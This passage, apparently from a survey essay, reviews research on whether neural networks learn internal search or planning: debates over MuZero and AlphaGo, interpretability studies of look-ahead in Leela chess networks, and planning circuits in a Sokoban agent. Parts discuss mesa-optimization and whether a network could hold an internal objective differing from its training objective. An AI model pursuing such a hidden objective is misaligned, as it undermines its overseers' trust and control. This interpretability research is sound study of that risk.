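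Real agents probably fall between the two versions. The network's learned search overlaps with the tree search if it looks through the same few moves, but adds to it if it does something different, such as working out whether an attack will succeed from a position at the edge of the tree, where the built-in search stops. The overlap seems to vary by task, since MuZero's performance dropped little on most tasks when it acted without its search, but much more in Go. Those results measure overlap in skill, though, not how the networks achieve it.

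Both versions also assume that training maximizes the performance of the whole agent, including its search. MuZero's training instead adjusts the networks to match particular targets, and the loss penalizes their mistakes even when the built-in search will later correct them.

### The exchange about AlphaGo

Two commenters debated this incentive on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *A mesa optimization perspective on AI valence*, an essay on whether AI systems could have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. One doubted that mesa-optimization usefully described MuZero or its forerunner AlphaGo. The other replied that gradient descent had trained the networks in both programs, and that gradient descent can produce mesa-optimizers.

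The sceptic answered that people had written AlphaGo's optimizer, the tree search. There could in principle be another planner inside its ResNet, a network in which each block adds its output to a running set of activations. The sceptic could not disprove this but doubted it, because the agent already had a planner, so there seemed to be "no incentive" for a second one, and because a ResNet was probably not capable of such a complicated task.

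The other commenter did not remember how AlphaGo's training worked, but suggested that the value network would have the incentive, and be more likely to search as well, if it learned to predict the outcome of games in which tree search chose the moves. The sceptic conceded the point.

AlphaZero meets that condition. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes how the program trains by playing against itself using tree search, with the result of each finished game becoming the target for the value prediction. MuZero does the same in board games. Suppose a chess position looks even, but the search usually finds a winning sacrifice, so the side to move wins 90% of the games that continue from there. On a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, a value network that outputs 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, while one that outputs 0.9 has an error of 0.09. Training therefore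 favors anything that helps the network detect the sacrifice, whether a memorized pattern or a calculation of the moves that follow. This training signal is noisy because each game yields only one result, which later moves also affect.

This answers the sceptic's first reason and leaves the second untouched. Training can reward a computation that the network is unable to perform.

In a comment on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger estimated that AlphaZero without its tree search plays at around International Master level, which is very strong but not superhuman. Hubinger suspected that the policy network already does some optimization internally and would have to do more to play as well as the full program.

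The critic in that discussion expected the reverse, arguing that a large enough collection of heuristics could reach any level of play. Even if the current network did something like a tree search, a larger one trained the same way might not need to. As networks get stronger without a built-in search, Hubinger's view implies that they contain more internal search, while the critic's implies that they may contain less.

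Another commenter offered a game in which heuristics seem useless. In its one-player form, the player starts with a random string. On each of ten turns, the player adds "A" or "B" to the end, and the SHA-256 function then replaces the whole string with a scrambled code. The player wins if the final code begins with a 1 in binary. Similar strings produce unrelated codes, so there is no pattern to learn, and the obvious way to choose well is to compute what each continuation leads to. The critic responded that the claim about heuristics applied to realistic tasks, but admitted having no definition of "realistic". Chess lies somewhere in between, since it has many patterns but also positions where one misplaced pawn reverses the result.

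### Search under a fixed amount of computation

The case for learned optimizers relies partly on compression. *Inner search processes are not compute efficient*, an essay from August 2022, argues that this part of the case is weak for modern networks. The essay defines search as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. It accepts that a search is often the shortest program for a task, but a short program can take a long time to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is probably about the shortest sorting program, but it needs 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items.

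A neural network has the opposite constraints. Programmers fix its size and number of layers in advance, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to get the best approximate answer within those limits. The essay's example is a budget of at most 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. An internal search would use up part of that budget, which could otherwise go toward a better direct policy. Gradient descent does little to offset this by favouring short programs. Penalties on large weights, such as the one in MuZero's loss, keep the weights small, but a network with small weights can still encode a very long list of heuristics.

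This also weakens the comparison with the human brain, the usual example of a learned optimizer. Evolution had to specify the brain through a much smaller genome, which strongly favored compression. Hubinger and colleagues themselves noted that deep learning has no such bottleneck, because it sets each weight directly.

A fixed budget also changes how the time penalty works. One pass through a network takes the same time whatever its weights are, so gradient descent does not penalize slow algorithms, though it cannot use any that don't fit in a single pass. The agent's designers face the trade-off over time instead. If a game program has ten seconds to choose a move, doubling the time per network call halves the number of simulations it can run.

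The essay allows for exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities to exploit. Search may require few resources there compared with the alternatives, and a preference for simplicity could then determine whether a system learns to search. The argument also allows for goal-directed behaviour without search. For example, a thermostat compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference, but never compares alternative actions.

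John Wentworth replied two days later in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) with two further reasons to expect internal search. First, some heuristics help with a very wide range of problems, so a search that uses them can take far less computation than trying candidates one by one. Second, search is recursive, because solving a problem produces smaller problems that the same machinery can solve. These reasons seem stronger for a general-purpose system than for MuZero's networks. An algorithm that can work toward any objective is less useful to a network that always serves the same one, although a chess game does contain many smaller goals, such as trapping a piece or protecting the king.

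Nobody in this debate had much evidence about what networks learn. According to *Searching for Search*, another forum essay, researchers had very little idea which algorithms to expect, and the term "search" becomes hard to define on closer inspection.

### What imitating a search rewards

Training a policy network on a search's visit counts, as MuZero and AlphaZero do, is a form of distillation, in which one system learns to give the same outputs as a slower or larger one. It pulls in the opposite direction from the argument about hard-coded optimization, and the loss function shows how. If $\pi(a)$ is the share of visits that the search gave to action $a$, and $p(a)$ is the probability from the policy network, a standard loss is

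$$\ell^p = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a)$$

The network produces a raw score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of action $a$ is $p(a) - \pi(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the network's probability for the action and $\pi(a)$ is the fraction of simulations the search spent on it. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.10, but the search finds that the move wins material and spends 600 of its 800 simulations on it. The derivative is $0.10 - 0.75 = -0.65$, so training raises the score sharply. If the search had spent 80 simulations on the move, the derivative would be zero and training would have no reason to change the score.

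The policy network therefore learns from the cases in which looking ahead changed the answer. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* notes that low-compute searches that mostly repeat the network's first preference can generate many positions but little new information about which moves to play. A strong search keeps producing corrections. The built-in search makes internal look-ahead less necessary during play, but it also provides the training signal most likely to teach the network to look ahead.

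However, that signal contains only the search's final answer. A search of 800 simulations calls the networks hundreds of times, and each call depends on what the earlier ones found. The policy network has to predict the search's result in a single pass, which is too little computation to copy the procedure. It could recognize patterns that tend to go with good moves, follow one promising line for a few moves, or roughly compare two or three candidates. The loss does not distinguish between these methods, and only the last would be an internal search.

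MuZero's networks have slightly more room than this suggests, because the latent state could carry partial results from one call to the next. This is a limited form of the memory that Hubinger and colleagues thought would favour learned optimizers.

Training can also reward the search procedure itself. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) trained a language model on search trees written out as text, one to three moves deep with two to five options at each branch. The model learned to evaluate positions, expand them and pass the results back to the root, all within one response. A network that only guessed the best move would score badly, because the loss covers every intermediate step. Writing out the search also gives the model more computation, since it runs once for each token. AlphaZero's policy network gets neither the worked steps nor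 the extra computation.

Distillation should therefore produce internal look-ahead only in a certain range of tasks. Where patterns are enough, as with the four stones in Gomoku, the network does not need it. In the SHA-256 game the pressure to look ahead is as strong as it could be, but there are 1,024 ways to play the ten turns. A network with a few dozen layers could not realistically compute them all in one pass, so it would fail to match the search. Look-ahead is most likely where patterns fall short but following a few forced moves is enough to find the answer. Chess tactics often have this form, because a check or a capture may leave the opponent with only one or two sensible replies.

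## Does the policy network in a chess engine look ahead on its own?

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, is the most direct test of whether a network that guides a tree search also learns to look ahead. Its policy network is normally used only to choose which moves a Monte Carlo tree search tries first, but researchers can run it without the search and take its top-ranked move after a single pass. Any look-ahead in that pass was learned in training rather than programmed. Without the search, a Leela network has reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best human players.

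### The network and the puzzles

The network that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Language models are also transformers, but this network has one vector of activations for each of the 64 squares instead of one for each piece of text. Attention heads move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much one square takes from the other, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. At the output, the score of a move depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues therefore thought the network might store information about future moves on the squares of those moves.

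This version of Leela learned by imitation. It was trained to predict the results of tree searches that an earlier Leela network had run while playing games.

Many chess positions don't require calculation, so the researchers looked for ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best continuation. A "move" here is one player's turn, so the first and third moves belong to the player solving the puzzle and the second is the opponent's reply. They discarded puzzles that a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, could solve. They also required Leela to give each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50%, and the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

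The filter favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture the piece there.

### Following one puzzle through the network

In one of these puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The knight move gives away a piece unless the rook move follows, so a network that prefers it has either calculated the mate or recognized a pattern that tends to go with one.

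Jenner and colleagues first used activation patching. They made one change to the board, on h6, that led Leela to rate the knight move poorly but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered board. They measured the effect as the drop in the log odds of the best move, $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability. In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, because the boards differ there. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from patching h4, where the rook would land two moves later. In the late layers, it came from patching g6, where the knight was about to go.

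The same sequence appeared across the dataset. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square cut the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, even patching whichever of the 61 other squares had the largest effect in each puzzle cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

To use information about h4 when choosing a move to g6, the network has to move that information from one square to the other. One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, stood out from the other 359. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that brings information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights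 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to compute what the later move would achieve. The network has 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. In puzzles longer than three moves, blocking the information that leaves the third move's landing square, only in the heads for the piece that would be standing there, lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking it in the heads for other pieces had little effect. This result is hard to explain by a memorized pattern alone, because rook heads would be useful for computing what a rook would attack from a new square.

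The last test was a probe that predicts the third move's landing square $t_3$ from the first move's, $t_1$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left( (U h_y)^\top (V h_{t_1}) + c \right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the activations at square $y$, training sets the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The formula has the same form as the one for an attention weight. The probe's accuracy peaked at 92%, after layer 12.

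These results meet the first two levels on the scale of evidence, because an observer can decode a future move from the network's activations, and those activations affect the present move. However, the results do not fully establish the second level under the stricter definition from the Sokoban research, which requires that changing the plan inside the network change its actions to match. Jenner and colleagues damaged the representation of the rook move and found that the knight move became less likely, but they did not insert a different future move to test whether the network would prepare for that one instead.

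### How far ahead, and in which positions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer lines. It reused the original puzzles for lines of up to five moves and added 2,200 puzzles with seven-move lines, in which the player being tested moves four times.

Information about the fifth move was usually both decodable and causally important. The seventh move appears to be close to the network's limit, because patching its landing square had a small effect and a probe for it did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Probes could find the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching the squares for those moves had no clear effect of its own. The network may use that information indirectly, or the probe may be picking up something the network doesn't use.

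The results depended heavily on the type of position. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captures the piece the player just moved and the player then moves to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. In three-move puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the player's first move, no single head had a strong effect. The layer 12 head also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in lines that did not.

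In a line with two sacrifices in a row, the same head brings information back from the fifth move's landing square as well as the third's. When the fifth move instead captures the piece the opponent has just moved, patching that move's landing square has barely any effect. A rule that applies wherever a sacrifice occurs in the line is more general than a stored response to a position, but it is still a rule about certain patterns of moves, and at least one group of puzzles did not fit it. Cruz concluded that the experiments could not distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

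### Does it compare different lines?

Jenner and colleagues examined only the best line. To test whether Leela also considers alternatives, Cruz looked for puzzles with two plausible three-move lines. Leela had to give each first move a probability of at least 30% and be confident in the moves that followed. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and neither line could end in checkmate. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified.

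Patching the landing square of line B's first move made line A's first move more likely, and vice versa. Patching the landing square of B's third move often had the same effect. The network's choice of first move therefore depends partly on what would happen two moves later in each line.

This doesn't establish that the network compares the lines internally. A policy network's probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the others. If A and B start at 50% each and patching lowers B's score by 1, A rises to 73% even though its own score hasn't changed. Cruz's result could therefore come from two separate calculations that are combined only in the final step, which programmers designed. The head in layer 12 seemed to work this way. In most of the two-line puzzles, it carried information back along each line with little exchange between them.

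*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) gives similar evidence from BT4, a newer Leela network. It approximates each part of the network with a large set of simple features, few of which are active at once, and lists the 100 features that most influence each candidate move's probability. The lists for the two most likely moves shared only 7% of their features on average, and 14% when both moves started from the same square. When the network gave one move a much higher probability, switching off a feature on one move's list changed later features on that list by 67% on average, but those on the other move's list by only 2%.

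The network therefore seems to assess its leading candidate moves in parallel. In Monte Carlo tree search, by contrast, the results for one move affect how much computation the others get. Every policy network, even one that uses only heuristics, scores all the legal moves and favours the highest-scoring one. This counts as search, meaning that the network evaluates several plans and selects one, only if the scores reflect predicted outcomes.

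One of Lin and colleagues' examples casts doubt on the idea that the network looks ahead. White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%. BT4 responded sensibly when the researchers altered one feature so that it treated h7 as defended by Black's rook, and the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%. But when they removed White's own pawn from g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, the probability rose to 91.7%. A search that ranked moves by their outcomes would put checkmate first with or without that pawn. This is a single position chosen to illustrate a blind spot, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

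These findings are partway to the third level on the scale of evidence. The network represents continuations of at least two alternative moves, and both affect its choice, but the experiments haven't found a step where it compares one line with another.

### Correct moves that the network discards

A network can also look ahead successfully and then play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) returned to the original 15-layer network. They passed each intermediate layer's activations to the part of the network that chooses moves, to see what it would have played without the later layers. Using nearly the same filter as before, they found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move was the top choice at some layer but not at the end, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

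The look-ahead mechanism was still working in these puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and patching that move's landing square had a similar pattern of effects in both sets.

Sandmann and colleagues also measured how often look-ahead is necessary, which the earlier studies had not. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still the top choice one layer before the end. They then cut the link from the third move's landing square to the first's in two heads, one in layer 12 and another in layer 13 that serves as a partial backup. The correct move stopped being the top choice in 44% of these puzzles, compared with 7.5% when they cut each head's strongest other link. The share of these puzzles that require look-ahead is probably higher than 44%, because the information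 can also travel by other routes. But the correct move often led by only a small margin at that layer, which makes it easier to displace.

A preference for safety appears to override the correct move. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network replaces the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues used hand-written measures from another chess program, such as king safety and the number of threats, to track the kinds of moves each layer favours. The late layers shifted toward safe moves. When the researchers adjusted the activations at layer 13 so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's choice of move, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this adjustment solved 519 that it had previously missed but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

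The evidence doesn't show that the network uses this preference for safety to evaluate the lines it looks at. If it did, the preference would be an internal objective that differs from the training objective, which would satisfy the last two levels of the scale. In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still on top after the final attention step, so the override happened in the last feed-forward layer, which processes each square separately. The network therefore seems to apply the preference to the result of the look-ahead rather than use it to guide the look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues did not work out how the network implements the preference.

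### Other chess and Go networks

A chess network can use deeper layers without looking ahead. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studied Maia, an eight-layer chess network that plays without search at an adjustable skill level. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once, the layers that most affect Maia's choice are deeper at higher skill settings. But a fork takes only one move, so a network can recognize it from the current position of the pieces. Maia may just be recognizing forks more thoroughly at those settings.

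In Go, the evidence leans toward heuristics. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) examined whether Leela Zero, an open-source network trained to predict the results of searches of up to 1,600 steps, had to search internally to do so. The study focused on ladders, in which the attacker repeatedly threatens to capture some stones and the defender extends them by one each time. The stones form a staircase toward the edge of the board, where the defender runs out of room. One of the defender's other stones in the path can save them.

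A Go player can judge a ladder by playing it out mentally, which may take dozens of moves, or by checking whether a stone is in the way. In Leela Zero, a very small part of the network determined the judgement. One channel, which is one of the 256 features the network computes for every point on the board, mattered far more than the rest and appeared almost as early as the network's design allows. This seems easier to explain if the network checks for a stone than if it plays out the ladder, although the study did not trace the full mechanism.

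A Go expert who commented on the study pointed to positions in which Leela Zero cannot detect that a large group of stones is one move from capture. The expert took this as a sign that such networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics", which nearly always work but fail in rare cases. A correct counting procedure would work for groups of any size.

The difference between the games may partly come from the networks' designs. Leela Zero is a convolutional network, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. An attention head in the chess network can link any two squares in one step, which makes it much easier to connect a future move with a current one on the other side of the board.

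### What this means for the incentive argument

Leela's network was built to serve a tree search and still learned to look ahead, so a built-in search does not remove the incentive for look-ahead. This counts against the sceptic in the AlphaGo debate, who saw no incentive for a second planner in an agent that already had one. The sceptic also doubted that a network of AlphaGo's type could plan at all. Leela's 15-layer transformer can look several moves ahead, but AlphaGo's networks were convolutional, like Leela Zero's.

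The forgotten puzzles show why the incentive remains. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on them, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. The search overcame the policy's low prior for that move because the network's value output rated the resulting position highly. If these positions had come up in training, the loss would have pushed the policy strongly toward the solution, even though a long enough search can correct the policy's mistake.

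The sceptic could still be right about a narrower claim, that having a tree search available reduces how much internal search a network learns. Leela's look-ahead follows a few lines for a few moves, mostly in sharp positions that make up a small share of the puzzles and probably a smaller share of ordinary play. None of these studies tested whether the tree search limits what the network learns. Testing this would require a similar network that learned from rewards alone, with no search to imitate during training or rely on during play.

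## Can training produce a complete planning algorithm inside a network?

Leela learned to look ahead by imitating the results of a search. A model-free agent has no world model or built-in search and learns only from the rewards that follow its actions, so if it plans, training on reward alone must have produced the planner. Its network has the same two outputs as MuZero's prediction network, a policy and a value. Any planner that training can produce in this network could in principle also form in the policy and value networks of a model-based agent, although the agent's own search might reduce the need for it. The best-studied model-free case is a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

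### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, an agent on a grid pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets in an 8×8 area surrounded by walls. The training set contains 900,000 levels, and researchers test the agent on levels it has never seen, so it can't rely on memorized solutions. In the setup Taufeeque and colleagues used in 2024, the agent receives a reward of −0.1 for each step, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for removing it, and 10 for finishing the level.

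Guez and colleagues designed the network, which they called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose memory has the layout of the board, with a vector of numbers for each square (32 in this case). It updates each square using that square and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere. Most of the research concerns DRC(3,3), which stacks three of these layers and runs the whole stack $f$ three times before each move:

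$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

Here $i_t$ is the encoded board and $s_t$ is the memory, which carries over to the next move. Each pass through the stack is called a tick. The network therefore applies nine layers in sequence for each move, and it can continue unfinished computation on the next move.

Nothing in this design specifies a plan, and neither does the training. The main update to the policy follows the direction

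$$\left(g_t - v(h_t)\right) \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed so far, $g_t$ is the discounted reward that followed action $a_t$, and $v$ is the network's own estimate of that reward. An action becomes more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse.

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the standard test levels. Two agents with planning built into their design solved fewer. I2A, which runs simulations in a learned world model, solved 84%, and ATreeC, a relative of TreeQN with a tree-shaped network, solved 57%. DRC(3,3) also worked on levels with more boxes than it had trained on, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

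When Guez and colleagues gave their network extra computation steps, its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A recurrent network whose memory was not laid out like the board gained nothing from the extra steps, so repeated computation alone is not enough to improve performance.

A programmed search could still do better on the hardest levels. A larger version of the network, DRC(9,1), solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes. A tree search that used the small DRC(1,1) as its policy prior solved 94%, but took ten hours.

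### Pacing to gain time

The trained agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels and proposed that the cycles give the network time to plan, even though each step reduces the reward by 0.1.

These cycles could easily be worthwhile. A four-step cycle reduces the total reward by 0.4, and finishing the level adds 10, so a cycle increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of solving the level by more than four percentage points. Most cycles begin within the first five steps, when a bad push could still make the level unsolvable.

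Several experiments support this explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues used a linear probe to read the planned box movements from the network's memory, and compared steps in cycles with other steps taken equally far into a level. They scored the plans by F1, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both false predictions and missed moves. On hard levels, the plan's F1 was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% at the other steps. The plan also grew by 2.03 squares per step during cycles, compared with 1.37 at the other steps.

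Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, the researchers made the agent wait just before a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for at least 30 steps.

They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents stood still, while the total time spent in cycles or standing still stayed about the same. Some cycles remained, and a few may be accidents.

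Waiting helps partly by preventing greedy moves. On levels that the network solved only with six extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. But training could have produced a simple habit of pacing back and forth whenever the activations for the next push are weak, without the network judging that its plan is poor and deciding to think longer.

### Reading and changing the plan

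Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) agent and looked for two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Both facts depend on what the agent does later, so neither is visible on the board.

The probes could predict both facts about a square from only that square's 32 memory values. Adding the values from the eight neighbouring squares barely improved the predictions, so the network seems to store each part of its plan at the square where that part will happen. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows.

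The plan became more accurate when the agent had to wait for five steps, or 15 ticks, before moving. In individual levels, the network extended several routes at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. This would have blocked the corridor, and the agent could not have got behind the box or reached another one. Within a few ticks, the network switched to a longer route that avoided the problem.

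These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they don't establish that the plans control what the agent does. To test this, Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels with a short and a long path for the agent to reach the boxes, and 25 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Rotating and reflecting them gave 200 levels of each type. The agent normally took the short option. The researchers then changed the memory by adding the probe vector for "never" at selected squares along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

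| Layer changed | Agent takes long path | Same, with untrained probes | Box takes long route | Same, with untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes' success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 points, so the modest gap for boxes at layer 1 is weak evidence. The gap at layer 3 is too large for this variation to explain. The experiments on Leela damaged a future move without inserting another. Bush and colleagues went further by inserting a different plan, which the agent carried out.

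However, the levels were simple and made for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar interventions on hard levels from the standard set, using their own agent and a more precise editing method. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action accordingly in 49.3% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box. Changing the agent's own planned path worked in only 20.7% of cases, even by this more generous measure. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. This suggests that the network keeps revising its plan rather than fixing it at the start.

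Bush and colleagues also tracked when planning appeared. They saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how accurately probes could read its plan and how many more levels it solved when given extra time to compute. The two measures rose together, which fits the explanation that the extra time helps by improving the plan, though the correlation could also come from general improvement in the network.

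### Other networks, another game and a test with AI researchers

The DRC's design suits Sokoban unusually well. Its memory has the shape of the board, and both pushing a box and updating a square of the memory depend only on neighbouring squares. A network without these advantages might not learn to plan.

There is less evidence of learned planning outside DRC agents trained on Sokoban. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which has no memory between moves, and preliminary results from probing a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan, a small maze game with moving ghosts. Taufeeque and colleagues report that a ResNet trained on Sokoban represents its plan in a way that affects its actions, though most of their other findings did not hold for it. In Guez and colleagues' comparison, a large ResNet eventually solved 96% of the test levels but learned much more slowly than DRC(3,3).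 After 20 million steps, the ResNet solved 14% and DRC(3,3) solved 80%.

In the debate about AlphaGo, a sceptic doubted that a ResNet could contain a planner. The ResNet results make it harder to rule out a planner on grounds of architecture alone, though Go needs far more complex plans than Sokoban. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

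MuZero's closest counterpart to the DRC may be its dynamics network rather than its policy network. MuZero applies the dynamics network repeatedly to a latent state that, in board games, is also laid out like the board. The dynamics network could therefore spread a plan across squares similarly, but these studies did not test whether it does.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested how easily researchers can find such plans. They gave the trained Sokoban agent to Station, an environment in which six AI agents choose research questions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. The agents received the main research question from Bush and colleagues' paper, which Chung co-wrote, but not its results, and had no web access.

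Du and Chung divided the paper's findings into 11 items. Over three runs, Station recovered an average of 8.33 of them, or 75.8%. It recovered 57.9% without two added mechanisms that kept the agents on one line of research and made them periodically reassess it. Other AI research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. One of the original paper's authors, judging six reports without knowing which system wrote them, agreed with the automated grading on 64 of 66 decisions.

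The models may have seen the 2025 paper in training, but the other systems used the same models and still recovered little. The Station result is mainly evidence about AI researchers and adds little to what is known about the network. The research agents readily found information about future moves, had more difficulty using it to change the Sokoban agent's behaviour, and did not discover that plans grow from both ends. An automated search for hidden planners might therefore detect a plan without finding the algorithm that makes it.

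### The algorithm in the weights

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of a DRC(3,3) network to identify that algorithm. The network has three layers of 32 channels each, and each channel is a grid with one activation per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 as path channels, which together hold the plan. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

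Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The later move stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, and then passes to a short-term channel.

To test whether these channels carry the plan from one move to the next, the researchers erased the channels' memory. At every step, they replaced the activations in a group of channels with those the network computed from the previous observation alone, starting with an empty memory. This cut the solve rate by 57.6% when applied to the 59 path channels, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Applying it to only 37 path channels, chosen at random to match the size of the other group, still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

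The algorithm starts plans from both the boxes and the targets. The first layers detect these and mark nearby squares in the path channels. Squares in front of a box get marks for pushing it onward, and squares beside a target get marks for pushing a box onto it.

The network then extends these fragments using its convolutional kernels, the small grids of weights that determine how each square affects its neighbours. One set of kernels continues a path in a straight line, so if a box would move right from one square, these kernels also mark the next square to the right. Another set starts a turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. The straight kernels have larger weights, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight. Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels a transition model because they encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it.

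A path stops extending at walls and targets, where other channels and the encoded board add negative values that cancel the spreading activation. The kernels spread negative activation along a path just as they spread positive activation, so the network can backtrack when a dead end weakens activation on the squares that led to it.

The researchers followed this in a 20×20 level. A path growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight because the straight kernels were stronger. It reached a wall, turned, and reached another wall. Negative activation from the second wall spread back to the junction and weakened the path there until the alternative could grow. The new path met one coming from the box. When the researchers made the activations near the second wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

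They repeated this intervention on cases from 512 other levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making the square positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative activation in those channels has other uses, including choosing between routes.

The network makes that choice at each square through short-term channels for different directions, which reduce one another's activations so that a small initial advantage grows until only one direction remains. The agent's movement channels then copy the chosen box route, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it. They also find a path for the agent to reach the box. Finally, a few channels pick out the next step and pass it to the output.

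This account also predicts that plans will fail on boards much larger than the training levels, because activation weakens as it spreads, and that strengthening the relevant kernels will fix this. The network did fail on a 30×30 version of the backtracking level, but it solved a 40×40 version after the researchers multiplied those kernels by 1.2. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and could no longer backtrack.

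Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed the same pattern of competition. In the main network, the competition had formed after 19 million of two billion training steps. The parts of the algorithm may have been useful before they were all assembled, because extending a path by one more square could help the agent with boxes slightly further from their targets. Performance could then improve gradually, which would help answer the worry that gradient descent can't reach a search algorithm because its parts are useless until assembled.

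### A small level, worked through

A level with one box shows how the parts work together. The room is a 4×4 grid with walls on all sides, with rows numbered from the top and columns from the left. The box starts at (2,2) and the target is at (4,4). The box can go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. The simplified network below has only one channel for pushing down and one for pushing right.

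| Stage | Squares marked "push down" | Squares marked "push right" |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the box and the target | (2,2), (3,4) | (2,2), (4,3) |
| Extend in straight lines | (2,2), (3,2), (2,4), (3,4) | (2,2), (2,3), (4,2), (4,3) |
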